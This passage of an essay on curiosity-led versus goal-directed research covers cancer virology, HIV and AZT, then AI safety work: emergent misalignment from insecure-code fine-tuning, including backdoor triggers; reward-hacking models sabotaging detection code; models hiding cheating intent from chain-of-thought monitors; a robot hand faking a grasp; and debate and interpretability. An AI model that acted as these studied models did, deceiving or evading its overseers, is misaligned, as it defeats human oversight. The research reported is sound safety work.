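Carl Baker, who led the programme and later the whole institute, liked to stand up at meetings and count how many people had died of cancer in the past few minutes. With so many dying, he thought, NCI could not wait for scientists to agree that a human cancer virus existed. He wanted it to prepare for every stage at once, from finding the virus to mass-producing the vaccine, as the Manhattan Project had done for the bomb. Scheffler compares the virus programme to "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". The Manhattan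 Project, by contrast, started from fission, which several laboratories had confirmed.

By the end of 1971, scientists supported by the programme had announced three probable human cancer viruses. Rival laboratories attributed one to contamination from mice and another to contamination from cats, and none was confirmed. Virologists began to joke about "human rumor viruses", as Vahlne (2009) recalls in *A historical reflection on the discovery of human retroviruses*.

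Wade's article describes a programme that had insulated itself from criticism. NCI paid for the research through contracts, which bypassed ordinary peer review. Panels looked at the contracts, but members had to justify votes against them in writing, and abstentions counted in favour. On one panel, six of the seven members from outside NCI held contracts from the programme. Several scientists told Wade that most of the important recent discoveries had come from people on ordinary grants, and one insider thought grants would have produced the same results for a sixth to a tenth of the cost. Nearly all of them asked Wade not to print their names, many for fear of losing their funding.

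In 1978, NCI ended the programme, and its new director asked a group of eminent scientists to take stock. Baruch Blumberg, who had discovered the hepatitis B virus, wanted a vaccine against it because infection seemed to lead to liver cancer. By Scheffler's account, the virologist David Baltimore objected that nobody understood how the virus caused cancer, and that preventing liver cancer in Africa would not fulfil their mandate to deal with cancer at home. Others developed the vaccine, which has since prevented much liver cancer. The programme's search had been for this kind of vaccine, but its advisers had defined the goal too narrowly to include it.

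### From cancer viruses to HIV

The search changed how biologists thought about cancer. In 1976 researchers found that the cancer-causing gene in Rous's chicken virus had come from a normal chicken gene. Cells therefore carry genes, called oncogenes, that can cause cancer without a virus when something alters or overactivates them. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) argues that NCI's programmes helped to undermine the virus theory they were meant to prove.

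The programme also made viruses easier to study. Scheffler (2019), in *The Search for Cancer Viruses*, describes an NCI-supported facility that grew viruses in bulk and shipped them around the country, which helped small laboratories that could not afford to grow their own.

Many of the animal cancer viruses were retroviruses, which carry their genes as RNA and copy them into the DNA of the cells they infect. In 1970 Baltimore and Howard Temin independently discovered the enzyme that does the copying, reverse transcriptase. Robert Gallo, who was looking for human leukaemia viruses at NCI, saw that the enzyme could be the basis of a cheap and sensitive test. If it turned up in the fluid around a culture of human cells, the cells were probably releasing a retrovirus. Normal human cells contain a similar enzyme, which other researchers had mistaken for the viral one, so his group spent years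 learning to tell the two apart.

They also needed to keep human blood cells alive long enough to test them. Gallo (2005), in *The discovery of the first human retrovirus*, recalls that one culture of leukaemia cells produced a virus, but the cells depended on a growth factor from embryonic tissue. The group lost its supply when a freezer broke down over a holiday weekend. While they were searching for a replacement, Doris Morgan kept some bone-marrow cells growing for months. These turned out to be T cells, a kind of white blood cell that the group had not been trying to grow. The substance that kept them growing, now called interleukin-2, allowed researchers to grow human T cells routinely.

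Gallo's group used these two methods to detect the first known human retrovirus, HTLV-1, in 1979. It causes a rare leukaemia of T cells, so a human cancer virus of this kind did exist, though it accounted for far fewer cancers than Baker had hoped. One journal rejected the paper because its editor believed there were no human retroviruses, but another published it in December 1980.

Six months later American doctors reported the first cases of what became known as AIDS. Patients were losing T cells, the cells that HTLV-1 infects, so some researchers suspected a related virus. At the Pasteur Institute in Paris, Françoise Barré-Sinoussi worked in Luc Montagnier's Viral Oncology Unit, which studied viruses and cancer. According to The Scientist's *A Look at the Discovery of HIV*, her stated goal was to find reverse transcriptase of the HTLV type. The institute reports that she ran the first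 tests on 12 January 1983 and had a clear signal by 27 January. In May 1984 Gallo's group published strong evidence that the virus causes AIDS. They found antibodies to it in 43 of 49 AIDS patients, and could not isolate it from any of 115 healthy heterosexual donors. Blood banks had a test for the virus the following year.

Vahlne doubts that anyone would have looked for a retrovirus in AIDS patients if Gallo had not already found one in people. He raised this doubt while arguing that Gallo deserved a share of the 2008 Nobel Prize, which honoured Barré-Sinoussi and Montagnier for discovering HIV. Regardless of who deserved the prize, the French group did use interleukin-2 and Gallo's test conditions.

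It is harder to say how much credit the virus programme deserves. Baker's history and the National Cancer Institute's *How Cancer Research Led to AIDS Breakthroughs* both claim that cancer funding prepared the country for AIDS, but Baker and the institute each have an interest in saying so. Abir-Am (2020), reviewing Robin W. Scheffler's *A Contagious Cause*, calls the War on Cancer a "spectacular failure" and complains that the book only alludes to the campaign's benefits for AIDS research. Gallo's group can at least show a direct connection, since they developed both methods while trying to find a human leukaemia virus.

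### AZT

The first drug for HIV, azidothymidine (AZT), came from a different part of cancer research. Jerome Horwitz made it in Detroit in 1964 with NCI grants (numbers given in Bennett, Bailoo and Panicker, 2022). AZT resembles thymidine, a building block of DNA, and Horwitz hoped it would stop cancer cells from copying their DNA. It did nothing for mice with leukaemia, and he put it aside without patenting it. i-Base's *Jerome Horwitz dies at 93* reports his remark that he had some very interesting compounds "waiting for the right disease."

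In 1974 Wolfram Ostertag showed that AZT blocks a mouse leukaemia retrovirus. This had no obvious medical use, because nobody knew of a retrovirus that infected people. Ten years later the drug company Burroughs Wellcome was testing its compounds against retroviruses, and a team that included Marty St. Clair found that AZT worked. NCI scientists then showed that it also worked against HIV in the laboratory. When reverse transcriptase builds AZT into the virus's DNA, the next DNA building block cannot attach, so copying stops.

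*When to start antiretroviral therapy* reports that 19 patients on placebo and one on AZT had died after 24 weeks in the first large trial. US regulators approved AZT in March 1987. It cost about $10,000 a year, according to Scientific American's *Remembering Dr. Jerome Horwitz and AZT*. The virus soon became resistant, and AZT on its own brought no lasting benefit to people treated early in the infection. Combinations of drugs brought lasting control of the virus in the 1990s.

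Erik De Clercq, a Belgian virologist, came close to finding AZT's use years earlier. In *On the Verge of the 3000th Publication* (De Clercq, 2026), he recalls that he had tested AZT against other viruses and had developed tests for drugs against retroviruses, but never used those tests on AZT. He had studied another drug, suramin, more thoroughly. In *Sixty Years at the Rega Institute* (De Clercq, 2025), he explains that he found it blocked reverse transcriptase and gave it to mice with leukaemia, on the theory that retroviruses cause cancer. The mice died anyway, and he lost interest until Samuel Broder of NCI telephoned in 1984 to ask about it as a treatment for AIDS.

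### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and his colleagues made their discovery on a much smaller budget. They published it in February 2025, and an extended version appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw.

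They then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Many of its answers were normal, but in others it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. Another AI model scored the answers. On eight questions that the team had selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions the rate was about 6%. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in several models, including one from Alibaba, with rates as high as 50%.

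The team called this emergent misalignment, and varied the training data to find out what caused it:

| Training examples | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Code with hidden flaws | Often misaligned |
| Similar requests, answered with secure code | Normal |
| Flawed code that the user requests for a computer security class | Normal |
| Helpful answers to harmful requests | Rarely misaligned, although the model helps with harmful requests far more often |
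| Flawed code only when a trigger appears in the request | Misaligned only when the trigger appears |

The most informative of these controls is the security class, where the assistant also writes flawed code but the user has asked for it, and the wider misalignment does not appear. The misaligned model therefore seems to learn less about code than about what sort of assistant would hide flaws from a user who trusts it. The trigger experiment is worrying because a developer who tested that model without knowing the trigger would find nothing wrong with it.

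### How the group found it

Betley has described the discovery as very lucky. In the autumn of 2024 the group had submitted a paper on whether fine-tuned models can describe the behaviour they have learned. Evans, who led the research, says in Filan's interview *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology* that one reason to study what models know about themselves is that a model with a goal its developers did not intend might tell them so, if it was honest and had access to that information.

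The paper was good enough to publish, but the group decided to strengthen it with more experiments, mostly on detecting hidden triggers. Betley also had a backlog of failed experiments. One was meant to test whether a model trained to write insecure code knows that it does so, but OpenAI's system had rejected the training data. He gave it low priority and spent a month on other things. The system later accepted the data.

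While trying out the new model, Betley asked it how aligned it was with human values. He does not know why he asked, since the experiment was about code. The model rated itself much lower than the original GPT-4o rated itself. When he told his colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley, she suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe to check whether it really was misaligned. It refused. They then asked for its three thoughts about humans and AIs, and after some attempts got a clearly misaligned answer.

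Betley lists several points at which the group could have missed the effect. They could have published without the extra experiments, or spent less time on them. He could have given up when OpenAI rejected the data. The effect turned out to be very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000, so the group would probably have missed it with a smaller dataset. He might not have asked about alignment, and Sztyber-Betley might not have suggested the check. Even the final wording of the question about humans and AIs gets a misaligned answer only about 5% of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have a 60% chance of seeing nothing unusual. Betley adds that a colleague might have asked a similar question anyway.

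### Follow-up work and use

Other groups soon reproduced the effect with simpler data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and found the effect even in very small models, so studying it took much less compute.

In June 2025 researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active components. One component, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotes from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned one behave better. The component could also help predict which models would be misaligned, so developers might use it as a warning sign in audits. Training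 on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the same thing can happen in more realistic training. Its researchers trained a model on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. After learning to cheat, the model also became misaligned in other ways, and when asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the code 12% of the time. The remedy resembles Betley's security-class example. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but the wider misalignment mostly disappeared. Anthropic said it had begun using this method in training Claude.

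Betley and colleagues say that much about the mechanism remains unresolved, and that alignment needs a science able to predict such effects in advance.

### Noticing the surprise

In both cases, people noticed the surprise partly because they had a goal. Barré-Sinoussi got her signal in 15 days because cancer researchers had spent a decade learning what a human retrovirus would look like in a test tube. Betley knew how the original GPT-4o rated itself, so the new model's low score stood out. Because he worked on alignment, it was also natural for him to ask the question. A software engineer who had fine-tuned the same model might have checked only its code. Expertise is not enough, though. De Clercq had the drug and the right test and still missed AZT's effect.

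A demand for impact stories would not have blocked the virus programme, because NCI had a stirring one about a vaccine for children with leukaemia. But a funder who judged such stories strictly might well have stopped Gallo in the mid-1970s. By then people had searched for human retroviruses for decades and repeatedly mistaken contamination for success. Sceptics also had good scientific arguments, including that retroviruses had been easy to find in the animals that had them, so someone seemingly should have found a human one already.

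Betley's project also had a reasonable impact story, and MATS would probably have rated it well. His stray question had no impact story, but it took a minute to ask and no funder would have heard about it. But a manager who made the group justify each experiment would probably have cut the leftover one, since Betley himself thought other work mattered more. The group needed a few spare weeks within a project that already had a purpose, much less than Flexner asked for.

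### The five questions

1. What did the researchers want? Gallo wanted a human leukaemia virus, Horwitz a cancer drug, and Betley's group a way to learn about models by asking them. Flexner's first premise holds for AIDS in a literal sense, since nobody could have aimed at a disease that doctors had not yet recognised. But these researchers all had practical aims, so their work does little to support leaving people free of them.
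2. Was an honest impact story available? NCI had one for its virus programme, and it was largely wrong. Nobody could have written one for AZT as an AIDS drug in 1964. After Ostertag's result in 1974, someone could have said that AZT was worth trying if a human retrovirus ever appeared. Betley's group could explain why it studied what models know about themselves, but could not have predicted emergent misalignment.
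3. How long was the lag? It was 13 years from reverse transcriptase to HIV, and just over two from the publication of HTLV-1. AZT took 23 years to become an approved medicine. Emergent misalignment influenced the training of a commercial model within about nine months.
4. What was the counterfactual? Two laboratories found reverse transcriptase independently, so that discovery was coming anyway. Without HTLV-1, scientists would still have found HIV eventually, but even a year's delay would have meant more infections from blood transfusions. Scheffler thinks that the links between retroviruses and cancer genes would have taken much longer to find without NCI's money, though Wade's critics thought ordinary grants could have bought the same progress for less. Similar HIV drugs followed AZT within a few years. Emergent misalignment is easy to produce once someone knows to look, and so many people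 fine-tune models that another group would probably have found it before long.
5. Who spotted the use? Cancer virologists saw that their methods might work on AIDS. Horwitz had moved on from AZT, and it was scientists at a drug company who found the disease it had been waiting for. Betley's group saw at once why its own finding mattered, while researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic did much of the work of turning it into something developers could use.

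## AI research done for other reasons that became useful for safety

Betley's group was already working on alignment when it found emergent misalignment. Alignment researchers have also borrowed ideas from people with no interest in AI safety, including neuroscientists trying to explain vision and theorists asking what counts as a proof. If outsiders produce such ideas anyway, a funder might conclude that alignment researchers can leave undirected research to others and just use the results.

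### From the visual cortex to language models

The brain's primary visual cortex contains "simple cells", each of which responds to an edge at a particular place and angle. Physiologists had described them since around 1960, but it was less clear why the brain has them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field, in Cornell University's psychology department, tested the idea that these cells describe natural scenes efficiently, because any one scene contains only a few of the many possible edges.

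In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated each small patch of a photograph as a sum of patterns. Their program learned the patterns by making this cost as small as possible:

cost = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

Here x is the patch, x̂ is the program's reconstruction of it, and each a is the amount of one pattern in the reconstruction. The first term measures the error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total amount of pattern used, and λ sets how much it matters. (They tried three penalties, of which this is the simplest, and all gave similar results.)

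Suppose a patch has two pixels, with brightness 3 and 4, and the program has three patterns: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reproduce the patch exactly with 3 of the first and 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7λ, or with 5 of the third alone, for a penalty of 5λ. Both descriptions are equally accurate, so the program chooses the one with a single pattern because its penalty is lower.

The program trained on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American Northwest. After about 400,000 patches, most of its 192 patterns were short edges at various positions, angles and sizes, much like those that simple cells respond to. An older method, principal components analysis, had produced patterns spread across the whole patch. Olshausen and Field concluded that accuracy and sparsity were enough to explain the main spatial properties of simple cells. The US National Institute of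 Mental Health had funded both researchers.

The method, called sparse coding, soon spread. *Representation Learning* (2019), a statistical review, says it profoundly influenced computational neuroscience, applied harmonic analysis and machine learning. Language researchers used it to split word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a computer. One analysis divided "apple" into components including "fruit", "dessert" and "mobile&IT".

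Olshausen later helped apply the method to BERT, a language model from Google. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) found a component that responded to "left" when it meant "departed" but not when it meant a direction. Another responded to measurements with a conversion, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". They wanted to understand how such models work and did not give safety as a reason.

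Safety researchers came to sparse coding through a different problem. They had hoped to understand a network by examining its neurons one at a time, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In September 2022, researchers at Anthropic published a possible explanation called superposition. A network may need to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons. These patterns interfere with one another, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) explains that the benefit of representing more concepts can outweigh the interference when few concepts are active at once.

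Three months later, Lee Sharkey and two colleagues at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, pointed out that sparse coding was designed for data of this kind. Their write-up, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, cites Olshausen and Field's paper. The team created artificial neural activity by mixing known components, then trained a sparse autoencoder on it. They were slightly surprised that this very simple network recovered the components. Their first results from a real language model were harder to interpret, but they published quickly so that others could build on the work.

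A sparse autoencoder minimises the same two-part objective, with a model's internal activity in place of the photograph. The main difference is speed, because the autoencoder calculates each description in a single step, whereas Olshausen and Field's program had to search for the best one. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic preferred the autoencoder partly because it could handle enormous amounts of data. They also worried that a more powerful search might find features in the activity that the language model could not use. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples from a layer of 512 neurons and studied 4,096 of the resulting features in detail, including one that responded to Arabic script. They credited Sharkey's team with concentrating on the method while Anthropic was still treating it as one of several options.

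Sparse autoencoders then became a common tool, and OpenAI's researchers used one to find the "toxic persona" component described earlier. Results on practical tasks have been mixed, and some researchers now doubt that the tool was needed. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in a much-studied image network. He blames faults in the network's design and weak tools for examining it. He reports that after ordinary design improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

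Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons in language models can steer behaviour about as well as trained tools, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If Cammarata is right, the solution the field borrowed was excellent, but the field had partly misdiagnosed the problem.

Anthropic's newer tool still reconstructs a model's internal activity, but from a description in words instead of a sparse code. One copy of a language model writes the description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did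 not say so.

### How a weak checker can catch a powerful liar

In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a prover who has unlimited computing power but may lie. They were interested in cryptography and wanted to know how much a proof reveals beyond the truth of its conclusion. László Babai arrived at a similar idea the same year while studying problems in group theory.

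A colour-blind person can use the idea to check whether two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. She hides them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, and asks a friend who claims to see a difference whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

Around the end of 1989, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way for such a verifier to check enormous sums. Within weeks, Adi Shamir extended their method to show that interactive proofs can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

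As a rough illustration of the method for sums, suppose the verifier needs the total of f(x, y) = x + y + xy over all inputs where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover says that the total is 5. It also sends the formula 3x + 1, and says that this gives the total over both values of y for any x.
2. The verifier checks that 3x + 1 adds up to 5 over x = 0 and x = 1, which it does (1 + 4). It then picks a random x, say 7, for which the formula gives 22.
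3. The prover now has to show that f(7, 0) and f(7, 1) add up to 22. It sends 8y + 7 as the formula for f(7, y), and the verifier checks that 7 + 15 = 22.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4, for which the formula gives 39. It works out f(7, 4) for itself, also gets 39, and accepts.

A prover who claimed that the total was 6 would have to send a false formula in the first step, such as 4x + 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at a random x. At x = 7 it gives 29 instead of 22, and the prover has to defend a new false claim. Eventually the verifier calculates one value and catches the lie. In this example the verifier could have added the four numbers directly, but with 100 variables it would have to add about 10³⁰ numbers, while questioning the prover would take only 100 rounds.

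In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, applied this theory to alignment in *AI safety via debate*. They wanted a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work people could not judge directly. In their proposal, two AI systems argue for different answers and try to expose errors in each other's case, and a person decides which one won.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether White can force a win from a chess position. The judge may be far too weak a player to tell, but can ask the debaters to play it out. If White really has a forced win, the debater who says so can win whatever the opponent does, and the judge only has to recognise checkmate. Irving and his colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge who can check only simple steps can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE. Theorists had studied debates with a limited judge as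 early as 1993, but they weren't thinking about supervising AI.

"AI Safety via Debate" first tested debate on handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debaters revealed, one at a time. With six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In 2024 Akbir Khan and his colleagues tested debates between language models about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate.

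The 2018 theory had a serious gap, because the honest debater might need an infeasible amount of computing power. In 2023 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras designed versions in which the honest side needs only a feasible amount, even against an opponent with far more. The approach had a precedent in 2008 work on checking an untrusted server's calculations.

Researchers had found another problem in trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many plausible steps without either side being able to tell which are wrong. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025, one AI breaks the claim into steps and the other estimates how likely each step is to be true. This lets the second AI express doubt without finding the error. The method is guaranteed to work only under certain assumptions, including that the argument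 does not depend on tiny changes in those estimates.

Debate remains mainly a research proposal. UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* points out that proofs that debate leads to honest answers apply only if training gets close enough to ideal play. Even then, they guarantee honesty in most but not all cases, and in some settings a single error could do great harm.

### Reasoning that people can read

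A language model produces text one short piece at a time, with a roughly fixed amount of computation for each piece. If it has to answer a long arithmetic problem immediately, it can do little computation first. Writing out the steps lets it do more and refer back to earlier results.

In 2022 Jason Wei and his colleagues at Google gave language models eight worked examples with the reasoning written out, then asked them new questions. The largest model's score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 18% to 57%. They called the written steps a chain of thought. They wanted better performance, but they also wrote that the steps gave an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, so their paper already contained part of an impact story for safety.

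In August 2022 the alignment researcher Tamera Lanham proposed overseeing models by reading their reasoning. The idea became much more practical after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In 2025 OpenAI reported that another model could read a reasoning model's chain of thought and catch it cheating on coding tasks. The chain of thought sometimes stated the plan to cheat outright. When the researchers trained a model not to write such plans, it learned to hide its intention and often went on cheating.

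In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from many organisations recommended monitoring models' readable reasoning but warned that the opportunity to do so might not last. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, calls this opportunity "new and fragile" and asks developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models were bad at changing their written reasoning when told to, so they would probably find it hard to hide things in it. By November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* was less encouraging. Models with better initial training can solve more problems without writing anything down, and later training can give them more control over what they do write. OpenAI expects both trends to make more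 intelligent models harder to monitor.

In December the UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar change in its pre-release tests of models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

If less of a model's reasoning appears in its text, people need other ways to inspect it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from fully decomposing models towards work that could help safety within about 18 months.

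Safety researchers needed little effort to get readable reasoning from models, because it also raised the models' scores. They could lose it if developers find that models score as well or better without it.

### A safety method that made chatbots useful

Influence has also run from safety research to the rest of AI. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. It's often hard to write down exactly what an AI system should do, and a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal may behave badly. They proposed letting people show what they wanted by comparing examples:

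1. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and chooses the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts these choices. If clips A and B score r and s, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is eʳ/(eʳ + eˢ). A lead of one point means a 73% chance.
3. The system practises behaviour that the reward model scores highly, while the person goes on comparing new clips.

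A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Nobody had to define a backflip mathematically. The experiments also produced a failure that still worries alignment researchers. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in 2019. In 2022 they used it to make GPT-3 better at following instructions. People preferred the answers of a version trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it that November. It became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, and competitors rushed to release their own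 chatbots.

The 2017 impact story was partly right. According to UK AISI's research agenda, most AI companies now try to keep their language models safe by training them to follow human preferences. But the story left out that this training would make language models pleasant enough for the public to use and so attract a great deal of money to AI, which was probably its largest effect. Some alignment researchers think this did more harm than good because it left less time to solve harder problems. Christiano replied in 2023 that simpler techniques, such as training models to imitate good answers, would have given companies much of the same commercial benefit. He also argued that researchers needed a basic method in place before they could study its failures. Nobody can rerun history to settle this, but funders who require an impact story could at least ask applicants who else would want the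 result.

### The five questions

| Case | What the researchers wanted | Use in another field | Lag | Who made the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding (1996) | To explain cells in the visual cortex | Interpreting language models for safety, 2022 | 26 years | Safety researchers at Conjecture |
| Interactive proofs (1985) | To understand proofs, for cryptography and group theory | Debate, 2018 | 33 years | Safety researchers at OpenAI |
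| Chain of thought (2022) | Higher scores | A proposal to oversee models by reading it, 2022 | Under a year | An alignment researcher, though the original paper had noted that people could read the steps |
| Human preferences (2017) | AI systems that do what people want | ChatGPT, 2022 | 5 years | OpenAI, where two of the 2017 authors had helped adapt the method to GPT-3 |

Neither Olshausen and Field nor the inventors of interactive proofs could have given an honest impact story for AI safety. Much of the delay before their work became useful for safety was due to the lack of AI systems that anyone needed to interpret or supervise, just as applications of number theory were delayed by the lack of computers.

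No single inventor seems to have been essential. Two groups arrived at interactive proofs in the same year. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski used a related method in 1997 to get similar edges from photographs. Before Wei's group, other researchers had tried having language models write out intermediate steps. Academics had also trained machines on human preferences before 2017, usually on smaller problems. The safety uses may have depended more on particular people, because few people were working on alignment in 2018 or 2022.

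### Can safety researchers leave the basic research to others?

Sparse coding and interactive proofs support harvesting a good deal. Safety funders paid for none of the original research and could hardly have chosen it in advance. Alignment is also a small field, so most useful ideas will probably come from outside it. Once Anthropic's researchers had described superposition, other researchers took only three months to try the right tool, sparse coding.

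But safety researchers had to do basic research of their own before they knew what to look for. Sparse coding had been in the literature for 26 years, and Olshausen had helped to apply it to a language model 21 months before Conjecture's report. Few people in safety paid attention until they had a theory of why single neurons were so confusing. (If the theory turns out to be wrong, that is another reason for the field to do its own basic research, since nobody outside it had much cause to check.)

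Borrowed ideas also needed further work before they were useful for safety. In the original theory of interactive proofs, the prover has unlimited computing power, so theorists had little reason to ask whether an honest prover could manage with less. Researchers who want to train real AI systems by debate have to ask this, because those systems have limited computing power. The 2023 and 2025 versions of debate are new theory that complexity theorists might not otherwise have produced for many years, if at all.

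For research to carry over to safety, someone also has to know both fields. Christiano had studied theoretical computer science as a graduate student before he worked on debate. Trenton Bricken, the first author of Anthropic's 2023 paper, had studied models of memory in the brain, and he also commented on Conjecture's draft. Many newcomers lack such a background. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports complaints from language researchers that people entering interpretability neglect mainstream academic work and so "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. A funder could hire people trained in other fields, or pay alignment researchers to read outside their own. Either would probably cost less than a large programme of undirected research.

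Safety researchers who benefit from work done for other reasons can't control whether it continues. The clearest example is readable reasoning, which companies adopted to improve performance and may abandon for the same reason. Safety researchers who want to keep it have to study what preserves it or persuade developers to accept lower scores.

These are also cases in which somebody made the connection to safety. Nobody knows how many other useful methods have been published in journals that alignment researchers do not read, so these cases cannot show how well the field generally finds useful methods in research done for other reasons.

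Safety researchers therefore seem to need basic research of their own, although most of what they needed here was use-inspired. The researchers who studied superposition wanted to inspect AI systems, and those who extended debate wanted to supervise them. Both groups could have given a funder a short, honest impact story, even if neither could have promised that the method would work.

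## Curiosity-led research inside alignment: agent foundations and interpretability

Alignment researchers have also done curiosity-driven research, some in interpretability and some in agent foundations, the study of what it would mean for a machine to reason and choose well in a world that contains it. Neither field has had a payoff on the scale of RSA or CRISPR, so their histories can't show how long research takes to become useful. But several of the researchers followed their curiosity even though they believed they had little time, and later published frank judgements of the results.

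### An agent inside its own world

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit founded in 2000, made agent foundations its main work in 2013. *Embedded Agency*, by MIRI researchers Demski and Garrabrant (2019), introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold every possible game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change and is smaller than it, so she can't store an accurate model of it. She is also made of the same stuff as everything else, and can alter herself for better or worse.

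Theorists understand agents like Alexei, who act on their environment from outside it, fairly well. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, considers every environment a computer program could produce and gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length. It picks the action with the highest expected reward. But no computer could run AIXI, so AIXI can't be part of any world it considers.

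Demski and Garrabrant wanted an equally clear theory of Emmy, whose situation they call embedded agency. They identified four problems: how she should choose, how she can model a world bigger than herself, how she can build a cleverer successor that respects her goals, and how she can keep parts of herself from working against the whole. Developers who want to build an AI cleverer than themselves already face the third problem.

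Even the first problem is harder than it looks. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10, wants as much money as possible, and knows its own code. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it takes the $5:

1. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".
2. If P has a proof, the program finds it and takes the $5.
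3. P is then true. The first half is plainly right. The second half concerns something that never happens, and logicians count such "if" statements as true.
4. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can prove this.
5. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. The program therefore finds a proof of P and leaves the $10 behind.

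More computation doesn't help, because the program has made no logical mistake. The failure comes from evaluating the consequences of an action that the program can prove it won't take. Ordinary probability doesn't solve the problem either, because the chance of an outcome given an action is the chance of both divided by the chance of the action, which is 0/0 if the program gives the action zero probability.

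### Logical induction

The second problem, modelling a world too big to work out in full, led to the field's best-known result. Probability theory deals well with ignorance about the world, such as whether a coin landed heads, but badly with ignorance about mathematics. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, but a reasoner who hasn't had time to compute the digit can't be.

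*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Each day a slow, reliable process proves a few more theorems and the reasoner sets new prices. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited amount to lose can make unlimited profits at those prices.

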